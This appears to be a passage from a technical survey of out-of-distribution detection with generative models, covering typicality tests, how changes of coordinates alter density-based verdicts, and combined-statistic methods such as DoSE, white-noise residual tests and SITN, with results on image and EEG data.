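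| Foreign source | Test on $x$ | Test on $e^x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.1, variance 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Mean 0.1, variance 0.79 | above 0.999 | 0.47 |

In each set of coordinates, the test detects one source almost perfectly and does no better than guessing on the other.

### Coordinates in which every point is typical

Le Lan and Dinh's first construction removes all differences in density. In one dimension, it replaces each value with the share of the distribution below it. The mean height of 175 cm becomes 0.5, and 161.3 cm becomes 0.025. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 throughout that range.

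In more dimensions, the construction is called the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement and handles the coordinates in order. It replaces the first coordinate with the share of inputs that have a smaller first coordinate, the second with the share that have a smaller second coordinate among inputs with the same first coordinate, and so on. Its Jacobian determinant at $x$ is the product of the conditional densities, which is $p(x)$, so the new density is $p(x)/p(x) = 1$ throughout the unit cube. The entropy and every point's negative log density are both 0. Every input and every batch is therefore typical for any margin $\varepsilon$, and density thresholding ranks all inputs equally.

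A normalizing flow comes close to providing coordinates in which the data have uniform density. If its latent codes exactly followed a standard Gaussian, applying the standard normal cumulative distribution function to each coordinate would make the density uniform.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that if the outliers are ambiguous in the uniform cube, anomaly detection must be just as hard in the original coordinates, because the points are the same. This is right for methods that use density alone, but other statistics can still detect outliers in the cube. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, starts from such shares and still flags the all-ones vector. Flagging points near the edge of the cube, where extremely tall people would fall, doesn't carry over to high dimensions, because in 3,072 dimensions about 99.8% of ordinary draws have at least one coordinate within 0.001 of an edge.

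The second construction, Proposition 1 in their paper, can give the inputs almost any density ranking one likes. Suppose the distribution has positive density everywhere in a convex space. Choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate unchanged except the last, and replace that one with

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt$$

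The Jacobian determinant of this map is $p(x)/s(x)$, so dividing the old density $p(x)$ by it gives a new density of $s(x)$. Changing only one coordinate out of thousands is enough to produce this new density.

If we convert each person's height to the share of people who are shorter, then stretch the middle 5% of that scale (174.6 to 175.4 cm) to ten times its length, the density becomes 0.1 for the people in that range and 1 for everybody else. The threshold rule then flags only people of almost exactly average height. The single-input typicality test does the same with a suitable margin, because the entropy is about 0.12 nats, and the negative log-density is 2.19 nats away from it for the people in the middle but only 0.12 nats away for everyone else. Le Lan and Dinh use the same pattern of scores to construct a case where both methods accept every true outlier and reject only true inliers.

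One can also construct coordinates in which the methods succeed, but this requires knowing which inputs should get low scores, and a user who knew that would hardly need the detector. Le Lan and Dinh warn that a malicious person could choose coordinates to manipulate a detector's results without changing the learned model.

### Swapping an inlier and an outlier

Fixing the distribution in advance limits the choice of coordinates but doesn't determine which points have high density. If the coordinates must make the data exactly Gaussian, for instance, then uniform coordinates and arbitrary scores are ruled out. But Proposition 2 shows that in two or more dimensions, for any density that is positive throughout a convex space, a continuous invertible map can exchange the densities of any two interior points without changing the overall distribution.

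The proof uses the uniform cube again. Map the data to the cube and, if necessary, apply a linear map so that a ball centred midway between the two points can contain both. Then choose a plane through the points and rotate the ball in that plane by an angle that depends on the distance $r$ from its centre:

$$\text{angle}(r) = \pi\,\frac{r_{\max} - r}{r_{\max} - r_0}$$

Here $r_0$ is the distance of the two points from the centre and $r_{\max}$ is the radius of the ball. At $r_0$ the rotation is a half turn, so the two points swap. At the surface the rotation is zero, so the ball joins smoothly with everything outside it, which doesn't move. Rotating thin shells by different amounts doesn't change volumes, so a uniform distribution stays uniform. Undoing the earlier maps restores the original distribution, with the two points swapped.

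In two dimensions, one can carry this out for the standard Gaussian and the points $(0,0)$ and $(3,0)$. Their shares are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.99865, 0.5)$, and a disc around the midpoint just fits inside the square. The first point was 90 times as dense as the second, and after the swap the second is 90 times as dense as the first. The map moves only the points inside the disc, which holds about a fifth of the probability. (In one dimension there is no room for such a swap. The only continuous invertible maps that preserve a one-dimensional distribution with positive density are the identity and the reversal that sends each percentile to its opposite.)

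This undermines norm-based tests on latent codes. Let $f$ be a flow whose codes follow the Gaussian perfectly, and let $g$ be a swap that preserves the Gaussian. Then $g \circ f$ is another perfect flow. Because $g$ preserves the Gaussian, the extra Jacobian term exactly offsets the change in latent density, so both flows assign the same density to every image:

$$p_Z(g(f(x)))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial (g \circ f)}{\partial x}\right| = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

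The two flows have the same training loss and generate the same distribution of images, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. But the first may map an image to the origin, where the norm-based test rejects it, while the second may map the same image to the sphere, where the test accepts it. The entropy-based test gives the same result for both flows when applied to the density of the images themselves, although it still depends on the coordinates used to represent the images.

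A trained Glow is unlikely to contain such a contorted rotation, since its layers and training procedure make some maps more likely than others. The better-fitted flow of Osada and colleagues improved the norm-based test on most kinds of input. But the good fit can't fully explain the improvement, because $g \circ f$ fits equally well. The architecture or the training must also contribute, and nobody designed either to put foreign images far from the sphere.

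Proposition 2 also implies that if a detector obeys the invariance principle and uses only the in-distribution probabilities $P$ and the input, it must accept all interior points or reject all of them. The map that swaps $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ leaves $P$ unchanged but moves the object at $x_{\text{in}}$ to $x_{\text{out}}$. Under the principle, the object's verdict must stay the same, so the detector must give both points the same verdict. This holds for any two interior points.

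No useful detector of this kind can therefore satisfy the principle. It has to use something besides the distribution, such as preferred coordinates, a set of categories, or a guess about where foreign inputs come from. This seems a better reading of the result than a demand that detectors be invariant, and it agrees with Le Lan and Dinh's own recommendation to state such prior knowledge openly. (The argument needs the density to be positive everywhere. Whether an input lies in the support at all does not depend on coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues build their reply on foreign inputs that lie outside it.)

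### Are pixels a natural choice?

Density-based methods can fail in ordinary pixel values even with a perfect density model, as in Le Lan and Dinh's picture of nearly black pixels. They use this picture to answer the objection that nobody writes photographs in altered coordinates, so a detector only has to work in the pixels everyone uses. They concede that people rarely tamper with inputs to mislead these methods.

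In the continuous form of this example, the three colour values of a pixel are spread evenly over $[0,10]^3$ for black, $[255,256]^3$ for white and $[10,11]^3$ for dark grey, and the density is

$$p(x) = \beta\,p_{\text{grey}}(x) + (1-\beta)\big(\alpha\,p_{\text{white}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{black}}(x)\big)$$

with $\beta = 10^{-4}$. Black has a volume of 1,000 and white a volume of 1, so they have equal density if white is 1,000 times rarer, which requires $\alpha = 1/1001$. The paper prints $\alpha = 1001^{-3}$, which must be a slip. That value would give white a density of about $10^{-9}$, so both methods would flag it, and the paper's image of 15,625 pixels would almost certainly contain no white at all. With $1/1001$, black and white both have a density of about $10^{-3}$, as the paper states, and dark grey has $10^{-4}$, so both methods flag only the dark grey.

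Changing coordinates from stored pixel values to light intensity reverses this result. Image files store roughly the 1/2.2 power of intensity, a step known as gamma correction, which gives more of the available levels to dark tones because the eye is more sensitive to differences there. Image software routinely converts a stored value $v$ back to intensity, which is $255\,(v/255)^{2.2}$ on the same scale. The table shows the densities before and after this conversion.

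| Colour | Share of pixels | Density in stored values | Density in light intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.9% | 0.001 | above 10 |
| White | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Dark grey | 0.01% | 0.0001 | about 0.9 |

Converting to light intensity compresses the dark end of the scale and stretches the bright end. White now has by far the lowest density, about 1/10,000 that of dark grey, and lies about 15 nats from the entropy, compared with 6 for dark grey. Both methods therefore single out the white pixels, as a viewer would. This is luck rather than a reason to prefer light intensity in general, because in a nearly white picture with a few black pixels, the same conversion would make the black pixels look the most normal.

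For a whole image, the conversion adds the sum of $1.2 \log v_i$ to the negative log density, plus a constant. If two images have the same density in stored values, but every value in one is half the corresponding value in the other, the conversion makes the darker image's log density higher by 1.2 bits per dimension. This is more than the 1.075 bits by which SVHN exceeded CIFAR-10 under Glow. Those two datasets have about the same average brightness, so the conversion would probably change their gap by less. But for datasets that differ in brightness, the choice between two standard ways to encode a photograph could determine which dataset has the higher density.

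Some common operations are harmless, and the formula for $T_Y$ shows which.

| Operation | Log determinant | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling pixel values to the range 0 to 1 | Constant | None |
| White balance with fixed factors | Constant | None |
| Red, green and blue to brightness and two colour differences | Constant | None |
| Cosine transform, as in JPEG | Zero | None |
| Stored values to light intensity | Depends on brightness | Favours dark images |
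| Red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value | Depends on brightness and saturation | Favours bright, colourful images |

The change of coordinates in the last row, to hue, saturation and value, can have a large effect. It multiplies a pixel's ordinary density by a factor proportional to its saturation and to the square of its value (its largest colour component). If two images of 32 by 32 pixels have equal ordinary densities and equal values, but one has a saturation of 0.5 throughout and the other 0.01, the log-density of the less saturated image is about 4,000 nats lower in the new coordinates. An entropy-based detector might therefore accept a faded photograph in one colour space and reject it in the other.

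JPEG compression converts the colours and applies a cosine transform. Both steps are linear, so they can't affect either test. It then rounds the results, which discards information and is therefore coarse-graining rather than a change of coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh's better argument is that pixel values reflect many choices that had nothing to do with anomaly detection. Manufacturers tune cameras for particular tasks, and they tuned film to perform well on the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for calibrating colour. Other choices include high-dynamic-range processing and shrinking photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. These examples establish that pixels are one convention among several, but not how much that convention contributed to the failures of 2018. Le Lan and Dinh propose it as a possible explanation and support it with proofs and constructed examples, but they do not retrain detectors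 on the same photographs in different coordinates.

Learned features have the same problem. Even if a representation keeps only relevant attributes, one per axis, stretching an axis changes the densities. For example, an animal's size could be represented by its weight or the logarithm of its weight, which hold the same information but give different densities. Le Lan and Dinh therefore doubt that anyone can say which representations suit density-based methods without knowing something about the anomalies.

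An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the same conclusion, although it dropped features rather than applying an invertible map. They measured how far the features of new images lay from those of the training classes in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. When they kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet from a given foreign dataset, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

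### Density relative to a measure

Statisticians faced the same difficulty when they tried to define how surprising an observation is under a single model, with no alternative for comparison. For discrete outcomes, a natural measure is the probability of getting an outcome no more probable than the one observed, and a small value means the observation is surprising. As Evans and Jang (2010) explain in *Invariant P-Values for Model Checking*, if outcomes are compared by density instead of probability, this measure changes with the coordinates unless the Jacobian is constant.

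Tail areas don't depend on the coordinates if values have a fixed order from less to more extreme. Lecture slides from CBMS-MUM (2012) compare the density at the observed value, relative to its peak, with the ordinary p-value, which is the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. They list invariance under one-to-one transformations among the advantages of the p-value. For example, the tallest 2.5% of people are the same people in any units. Images have no such order, and the order that density was meant to provide can change with the coordinates.

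Evans and Jang solve the problem by treating a continuous model as an approximation to a discrete one, since every instrument has finite accuracy. They divide the space of measured values into small cells of equal volume, so the density at a point is roughly proportional to the probability of its cell. A change of coordinates makes the cell volumes unequal, and dividing the new density by the distortion corrects for this. The corrected p-value therefore equals the one computed from the density of the measured values, whatever the coordinates.

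Evans and Jang applied the correction to the Jarque–Bera test, a common check of whether data are normally distributed, and found that volume distortions affected the result even in very large samples. For the Shapiro–Wilk test, another normality check, the effect was small and disappeared as the sample grew.

Their method settles how to write a chosen statistic, but not which statistic to choose. Take a standard Gaussian in $k$ dimensions. If one assesses the whole vector, the p-value is the probability of a norm at least as large as the one observed. The origin has a p-value of 1 and is the least surprising point there is, as under the old threshold rule. If one assesses only the squared norm $t$, the corrected density is proportional to

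$$t^{(k-1)/2}\,e^{-t/2}$$

which peaks at $t = k-1$. For $k$ greater than 1 the test is then two-sided, and the origin has a p-value of 0, as in the norm-based test. Both results are invariant in Evans and Jang's sense, and they contradict each other about the origin.

For photographs, it is also unclear which values count as measured. The 256 levels of a stored image are equal steps of gamma-corrected brightness, whereas the sensor usually responds in proportion to light intensity. The cells are equal in stored values if the file counts as the measurement, and equal in intensity if the sensor reading does. The white pixels in Le Lan and Dinh's picture pass in the first case and fail in the second.

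The physicist Edwin Jaynes had met the problem in the definition of entropy itself. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he notes that the usual formula for a continuous distribution, $-\int p \log p$, lacks invariance and was never derived from anything. Taking the limit of finer and finer discrete distributions leads instead to

$$H_c = -\int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

where $m(x)$ is proportional to the density of the discrete points in the limit. Under a change of coordinates, $p$ and $m$ pick up the same factor, which cancels in the fraction. One can define a typicality test in the same way, by comparing $-\log\big(p(x)/m(x)\big)$ with $H_c$, and its verdicts won't depend on the coordinates.

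They will depend on $m$. The ordinary test on $x$ sets $m$ to 1 everywhere. The test on $e^x$ amounts to a test on $x$ with $m(x) = e^{x_1 + \dots + x_d}$. Choosing coordinates and choosing a reference measure are therefore the same decision, and Le Lan and Dinh make the same diagnosis when they describe a density as a fraction whose denominator is volume. (They suggest putting a second distribution in the denominator, since the ratio of two densities is the same in all coordinates.)

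Jaynes saw that his formula does not determine $m$. He took $m$ to be, up to a constant, the distribution that expresses complete ignorance, and looked for it in the symmetries of the problem. Suppose two observers estimate the rate of some process with watches that run at different speeds, and neither knows anything about the time scale. They are in the same state of knowledge, so they should assign the same distribution. The only distribution that meets this requirement is proportional to 1 divided by the rate.

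Photographs probably do not have enough symmetry for this. Doubling the exposure doubles every light intensity, and one could require that this make no difference. That would fix how $m$ changes as an image gets brighter overall, but not how $m$ weights a face relative to a house number. Determining $m$ completely would require many more such transformations, and choosing them is again a judgement about which images belong together.

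*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) takes up Le Lan and Dinh's challenge differently, by scoring an input with the gradient of its log likelihood with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. The coordinates add a log determinant to the log likelihood, but this term depends only on the input, so it vanishes on differentiation:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_Y^\theta(f(x)) = \nabla_\theta \log p_X^\theta(x)$$

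The paper proves a similar result for the lower bound that a VAE computes. It also observes that gradient descent follows the same path in either representation, which may explain why maximizing likelihood can produce a good image generator even though likelihood is unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The gradient avoids the consequence of Proposition 2 because it depends on both the distribution and the family of models, meaning the other densities the network could have represented with slightly different parameters. The equation holds if one carries the same family over to the new coordinates. But a developer who switches from stored values to light intensities would normally train the same architecture on the new numbers, which gives a different family with different gradients.

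## Tests that combine several statistics

The obvious way to improve a test that relies on one statistic is to add others. The all-ones vector passes a test on the norm but fails one on the average, so a detector that checked both would flag it.

### Density of states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues built a general method on this idea and called it DoSE, for density of states estimation. In statistical physics, the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some property, such as energy. DoSE estimates how often each value of a statistic occurs among the training images, and flags images whose values are rare. It has six steps:

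1. Train a generative model on in-distribution images, holding back a random share of them.
2. Compute several statistics $T_1, \dots, T_k$ for every training image.
3. Fit a density $\hat p_j$ to the values of each statistic. The simplest way is a kernel density estimate (KDE), which puts a small bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves.
4. Score an image by adding up the log densities of its statistics, with a low total counting as suspicious:

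$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \hat p_j(T_j(x))$$

5. Check that the held-back images get similar scores to the training images.
6. Choose a threshold that rejects an acceptable share of the held-back images.

Step 5 matters because, if a model has memorised its training images, new images from the same source will appear out-of-distribution. Morningstar and colleagues at first had this problem to an extreme degree with Glow, and had to penalise large weights to prevent it.

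For Glow, DoSE uses three statistics: the log likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the latent term and the Jacobian term. A second version of DoSE replaces the separate densities with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training points in the space of all the statistics. The table gives AUROC values on single images for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

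| OOD images | Entropy-based | DoSE with KDE | DoSE with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |

DoSE also helped in the case that Nalisnick and colleagues had the most trouble with, a Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The entropy-based test had an AUROC of 0.634, while the two versions of DoSE reached 0.861 and 0.949, because they use the latent and Jacobian terms separately instead of adding them, which would let them cancel. For CIFAR-100 and upside-down photographs, none of the three statistics carries much signal, so combining them doesn't help.

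### A density criterion in the space of statistics

DoSE applies the old density threshold rule to the statistics instead of the pixels. This is an improvement because, with two or three dimensions instead of 3,072, differences in volume no longer outweigh differences in density. But the density of a statistic, like that of an image, depends on how it is represented.

The standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions shows how badly this can go. Let $u = \|x\|^2/2$, which is minus the log density of $x$ up to a constant. Among draws, the density of $u$ is proportional to

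$$u^{d/2-1}e^{-u}$$

It peaks at $u = d/2 - 1$, so a DoSE detector that uses the log density rejects the origin, as intended. Now suppose one fits the detector to the density of $x$ itself rather than its logarithm. This statistic is proportional to $e^{-u}$, and the change-of-variables formula divides the expression above by $e^{-u}$, which leaves

$$u^{d/2-1}$$

That grows without limit as $x$ moves away from the origin, so the detector would rate a point as more normal the farther out it lies. Both statistics carry exactly the same information. (Nobody would choose the second in practice, if only because a computer would round nearly all its values to zero, but nothing in the method rules it out.)

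Linear changes of scale are less of a problem. With KDE, changing a statistic from nats to bits adds the same constant to every score, provided the width of the bell curves is rescaled to match. The SVM uses distances, so a statistic with a large spread would dominate the others. Morningstar and colleagues therefore first rotate and rescale the statistics to make them uncorrelated and equally spread out, correcting for what they call "wildly different variance".

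Adding up separate log densities also treats the statistics as independent. Glow's three statistics cannot be independent, because one is the sum of the other two. Suppose the latent and Jacobian terms each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 among in-distribution images. An image that is 1.5 above average on the latent term and 1.5 below average on the Jacobian term is ordinary on each, and its log likelihood is exactly average. But the difference between its two terms is 3 above the average difference, which is almost 7 standard deviations. The KDE version misses this image, though the SVM version could catch it.

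Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound on how often in-distribution inputs fall outside the typical set, and tried to use it to find the most informative statistic. The bound's values were indistinguishable for several statistics, so the researchers used all of them. Even if the values had differed, the bound would have been a questionable guide, because it concerns only in-distribution inputs and does not measure which out-of-distribution inputs a statistic detects.

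They also tested how much poorly chosen statistics harm detection. They took a detector trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, and added artificial statistics that were pure noise for both datasets. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01. Adding roughly 80 statistics on which every MNIST image scored as perfectly typical lowered it by the same amount. They concluded that there may be no strong need to choose the statistics carefully.

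That seems too optimistic, because the digits in this experiment were very easy to tell from clothing. Each useless statistic adds noise with a variance of half a squared nat to the score, so 10,000 of them add a standard deviation of about 71 nats. The original gap between the datasets must have been hundreds of nats for them to remain distinguishable. With a gap of 5 nats, 100 useless statistics would lower the AUROC to about 0.69.

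Using more statistics also doesn't rule out undetectable sources like those of Zhang and colleagues. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a test based on a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over many variables from distributions over smaller groups of them. The test uses the likelihood of each group as a separate statistic and measures the distance between the average vector of likelihoods in a batch and the average the circuit predicts. Two sources that agree on all these averages are at distance zero even if they differ in other ways, which is why the paper calls the distance a pseudo-metric.

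### Testing for leftover correlation

Wang and colleagues took another route. Instead of collecting whatever numbers a model provides, they asked what an in-distribution input should look like after the model has explained all it can. Take each pixel value, subtract an autoregressive model's prediction of it, and divide by the usual size of the error:

$$R_t = \frac{x_t - \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}]}{s_t}$$

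If the image comes from the model's distribution, these residuals are white noise, meaning they all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. If the image comes from elsewhere, the predictions tend to miss some of its structure, which remains in the residuals. For instance, when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is given images of celebrity faces, the outlines of the faces are still visible in the residuals.

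To detect leftover structure, the test multiplies each residual by the one $l$ places later and averages the products. This gives the autocorrelation $\hat\rho_l$ at lag $l$. The Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series, adds up the squares over a set of lags:

$$Q = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

For white noise, each lag contributes about 1 to $Q$, so a much larger $Q$ marks the input as suspicious. Wang and colleagues use only lags that are multiples of 96, up to 1,200. A colour image 32 pixels wide has 96 values per row, so these lags compare each value with the ones directly below it, where foreign images showed the most correlation.

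For the standard Gaussian, the best prediction of every coordinate is 0, so the residuals are the coordinates themselves. For the all-ones vector, every residual is 1 and so is every product of two residuals. The autocorrelation is therefore 1 at all 12 lags, and $Q$ is 12 × 3,072 = 36,864. The table compares this vector with the other points on which single statistics disagreed.

| Point | Norm | Box–Pierce statistic |
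|---|---|---|
| An ordinary draw | 55.4 ± 0.7 | about 15 ± 6 |
| All coordinates 1 | 55.4 | 36,864 |
| Coordinates alternating between 1 and −1 | 55.4 | 36,864 |
| An ordinary draw, sorted in ascending order | 55.4 ± 0.7 | above 2,000 |
| The origin | 0 | 0 |

The test flags the all-ones vector by a very large margin. It also flags the sorted draw, which the norm, the average and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test all missed. But it gives the origin the lowest possible score, because a string of zeros has no correlation, so it fails to detect the example that first motivated the argument for typicality.

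Wang and colleagues compared their white-noise test with one-sided and two-sided likelihood tests on six pairs of image datasets. With deep autoregressive models, the white-noise test had a higher AUROC than the two-sided test on all but one pair. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test scored 0.97 on CelebA and 0.83 on SVHN, while the two-sided test scored 0.77 and 0.69. The exception was a model trained on small ImageNet photographs and tested on SVHN, where the white-noise test scored 0.62 and the two-sided test scored 0.93.

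A linear model, which captures only the means and correlations of the pixels, worked about as well in place of the deep network. Its AUROC was 0.95 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting SVHN, and between 0.90 and 0.99 on the pairs with other training sets. So the standard pairs of datasets differ in such simple ways that success on them is weak evidence that a detector recognises content.

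For a harder comparison, Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against only the unrelated classes in CIFAR-100, dropping vehicles and all animals except insects. The white-noise test now had an AUROC of 0.58 with the autoregressive model and 0.60 with the linear one. It reached 0.84 when applied to what a VAE failed to reconstruct. The test no longer consistently beat the alternatives on artificial images that blended two object classes. Wang and colleagues concluded that tests without examples of foreign inputs are probably best designed for each problem, using what is known about the likely outliers, as they had done to a small extent in choosing vertical lags.

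### A typicality penalty on reconstruction error

Osada and colleagues combined the norm with a measurement of a different kind. A normalizing flow is invertible on paper, but a computer rounds numbers, so mapping an image to its latent code and back returns a slightly different image. They argue that this reconstruction error is larger for images away from the training data, because the flow stretches space more violently there. Before mapping the code back, they also push it towards the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, by a distance of

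$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\| - \sqrt d}{\sqrt d}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 50$, the setting used for CIFAR-10, a code 0.7 from the sphere moves by less than 0.01, while one 8.4 away moves by more than 1. The push therefore adds error mainly to images whose codes have atypical norms.

On small ImageNet photographs, the average AUROC over ten kinds of foreign input was 0.887 for the norm alone, 0.799 for plain reconstruction error and 0.974 for the combination. For celebrity faces, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.956. The penalty made no difference for one type of adversarial image, which the norm-based test could not detect. Osada and colleagues say this is by design.

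### Goodness-of-fit in the latent space

Bomatter and colleagues return to the idea of treating one latent code as thousands of independent draws, this time with a modern flow. Their models transform noise into images gradually, and running the process backwards turns an image into noise. If the image is in-distribution, the 3,072 values of that noise should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They test this with two statistics:

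- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with the normal curve, much as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does. It is about 1 for an ordinary draw and about 1,187 for the origin.
- The second statistic measures how unevenly the noise spreads over different frequencies, as the standard deviation of its power spectrum divided by the mean. It is about 1 for white noise and 55 for the all-ones vector.

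Signal in the Noise (SITN) puts the two statistics on one scale by converting each into the share of held-out in-distribution images with a smaller value. It takes the larger share as the score, so an image is suspicious if either statistic is unusually high. Together, the statistics catch every artificial point in the table above.

| Trained on | OOD images | Low density | Entropy-based | DoSE | SITN |
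|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

All the methods in each row use the same trained model. DoSE does much worse on faces here than in the 2020 experiments (0.432 versus 0.976). Plain likelihood also fell, from 0.914 to 0.496, so the change probably comes from the model or from how each group prepared the images, not from DoSE itself.

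Bomatter and colleagues also damaged CIFAR-10 test images in 19 ways, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression. The average AUROC was 0.59 for likelihood, 0.69 for the entropy-based test, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for SITN. On images with reduced contrast, however, SITN scored 0.60, against 0.69 for the entropy-based test.

How the statistics were combined also mattered. When they combined the same two statistics using DoSE's density estimates, the AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.915 on SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 on CelebA. One likely reason is that a density estimate also penalises unusually low values. Noise that fits the normal curve exceptionally well is rare, but it is hardly a sign of an out-of-distribution image. Taking the larger share avoids this problem, but it only works if one knows which direction is suspicious for each statistic.

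SITN is more sensitive than the norm-based test, but it also depends on the latent axes that the network and its training happen to produce. Rotating all latent codes around the origin gives an equally good flow and leaves every norm unchanged, so it would not affect the norm-based test. But the right rotation would move the all-ones vector to a point where both of SITN's statistics have values typical of an ordinary draw. In the noise images that Bomatter and colleagues display, large patches of plain background are still visible, which suggests that the latent axes stay close to those of the original pixels. This probably helps the test, but it also causes the test's clearest failure, which is that it flags ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

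### Evidence from brain recordings

Most of these results come from the same few sets of small photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, which shares two authors with the SITN paper, tests the methods on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It uses two hospital datasets, each with more than 1,000 participants, and divides the 19-channel recordings into two-second segments. For each dataset, likelihood, the entropy-based test, DoSE and SITN all use the same flow model, trained without labels.

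The foreign inputs are test segments altered in five ways that could happen in a clinic, each at three settings. One can record at the wrong sampling rate, plug electrodes into the wrong sockets, measure voltages against a different reference electrode, or filter out too many low or high frequencies. The table gives AUROC values for one dataset, from Temple University Hospital, at the strongest setting of each. (The three references have no natural order, and the table uses the bipolar one.)

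| Alteration | Low density | Entropy-based | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Low frequencies removed | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| High frequencies removed | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Average of all 15 conditions | 0.522 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.903 |

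As with photographs, the model gives smooth signals higher densities than real ones. Removing high frequencies or sampling too fast makes a signal smoother, and a completely flat recording gets the highest density of all. The earlier formula for the loss caused by an upper limit, $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, is also reasonably accurate, predicting 0.755, 0.709, 0.887, 0.535 and 0.969 for the five alterations.

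On single inputs, the two-sided test based on entropy beat plain likelihood in 28 of 55 comparisons, or about half. In each EEG dataset it had the higher AUROC in 9 of 15 conditions, losing whenever the channels or the reference were altered. Several of these wins mean little, such as 0.504 against 0.475. In the image experiments it won on 2 of 6 pairs of datasets and 8 of 19 kinds of damage. Its average AUROC is higher mainly because likelihood fails almost completely in some conditions.

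DoSE improved more clearly on likelihood, with a higher AUROC in 12 of the 15 conditions on the Temple data and all 15 on the other dataset. On the Temple data, though, it barely outperformed the entropy-based test.

A classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal was 80.5% accurate on unaltered segments, but only 67.5% accurate when the test data also included segments with the wrong sampling rate. Using SITN to reject segments raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 80.7%.

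### Can the choice be removed?

SITN's two statistics are sensible, but they still had to be chosen. Requiring an input to pass every possible test would avoid that choice but reject every input, since every point is atypical by some statistic. The theory of algorithmic randomness, which Andrey Kolmogorov, Per Martin-Löf and others developed from the 1960s on, deals with this by giving less weight to tests with longer descriptions.

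The Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Write $K(x \mid P)$ for this length when the program may consult the distribution $P$ for free. Subtracting it from the surprise of $x$, meaning the length of its code under $P$, gives the randomness deficiency:

$$\delta(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x \mid P)$$

A large deficiency means that $x$ has a much shorter description than it should have as a draw from $P$, so it contains a regularity that $P$ does not account for. Draws from $P$ rarely do. If no program may be the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-K(x \mid P)}$ over all outcomes is at most 1, and therefore

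$$\sum_x P(x)\,2^{\delta(x)} = \sum_x 2^{-K(x \mid P)} \le 1$$

A draw therefore has a deficiency of $k$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For 20 bits, that probability is less than one in a million.

When the coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, every sequence with 75 heads has a surprise of 81 bits. A short program can print 75 heads followed by 25 tails, so that sequence has a high deficiency. For most other sequences with 75 heads, the program has to specify one of $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities, which takes about 78 bits, plus a few more for the number of heads, so the deficiency is close to zero. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of only 42 bits, but its description is even shorter, so for a suitable programming language a test based on the deficiency flags it too.

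This test is universal, meaning that the scores of any other test that satisfies the same inequality and can be approximated from below by a computer exceed the deficiency by at most a constant, which depends on the test but not on the input. Counting runs, measuring the norm and comparing neighbouring pixels all have short descriptions, so their constants are small. A statistic built around one ordinary draw $x^*$ has to include a description of $x^*$. That description is about as long as the surprise of $x^*$, so the constant is large enough to offset the high score that the statistic gives $x^*$.

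A change of coordinates also affects the deficiency less than it affects density. For discrete data such as stored image files, recoding does not change the probabilities, and it changes $K$ by no more than about the length of the recoding program. The program for a standard conversion between colour formats is short, so the deficiency changes little. A program designed to swap two particular photographs would have to contain them, so it could change the deficiency a great deal.

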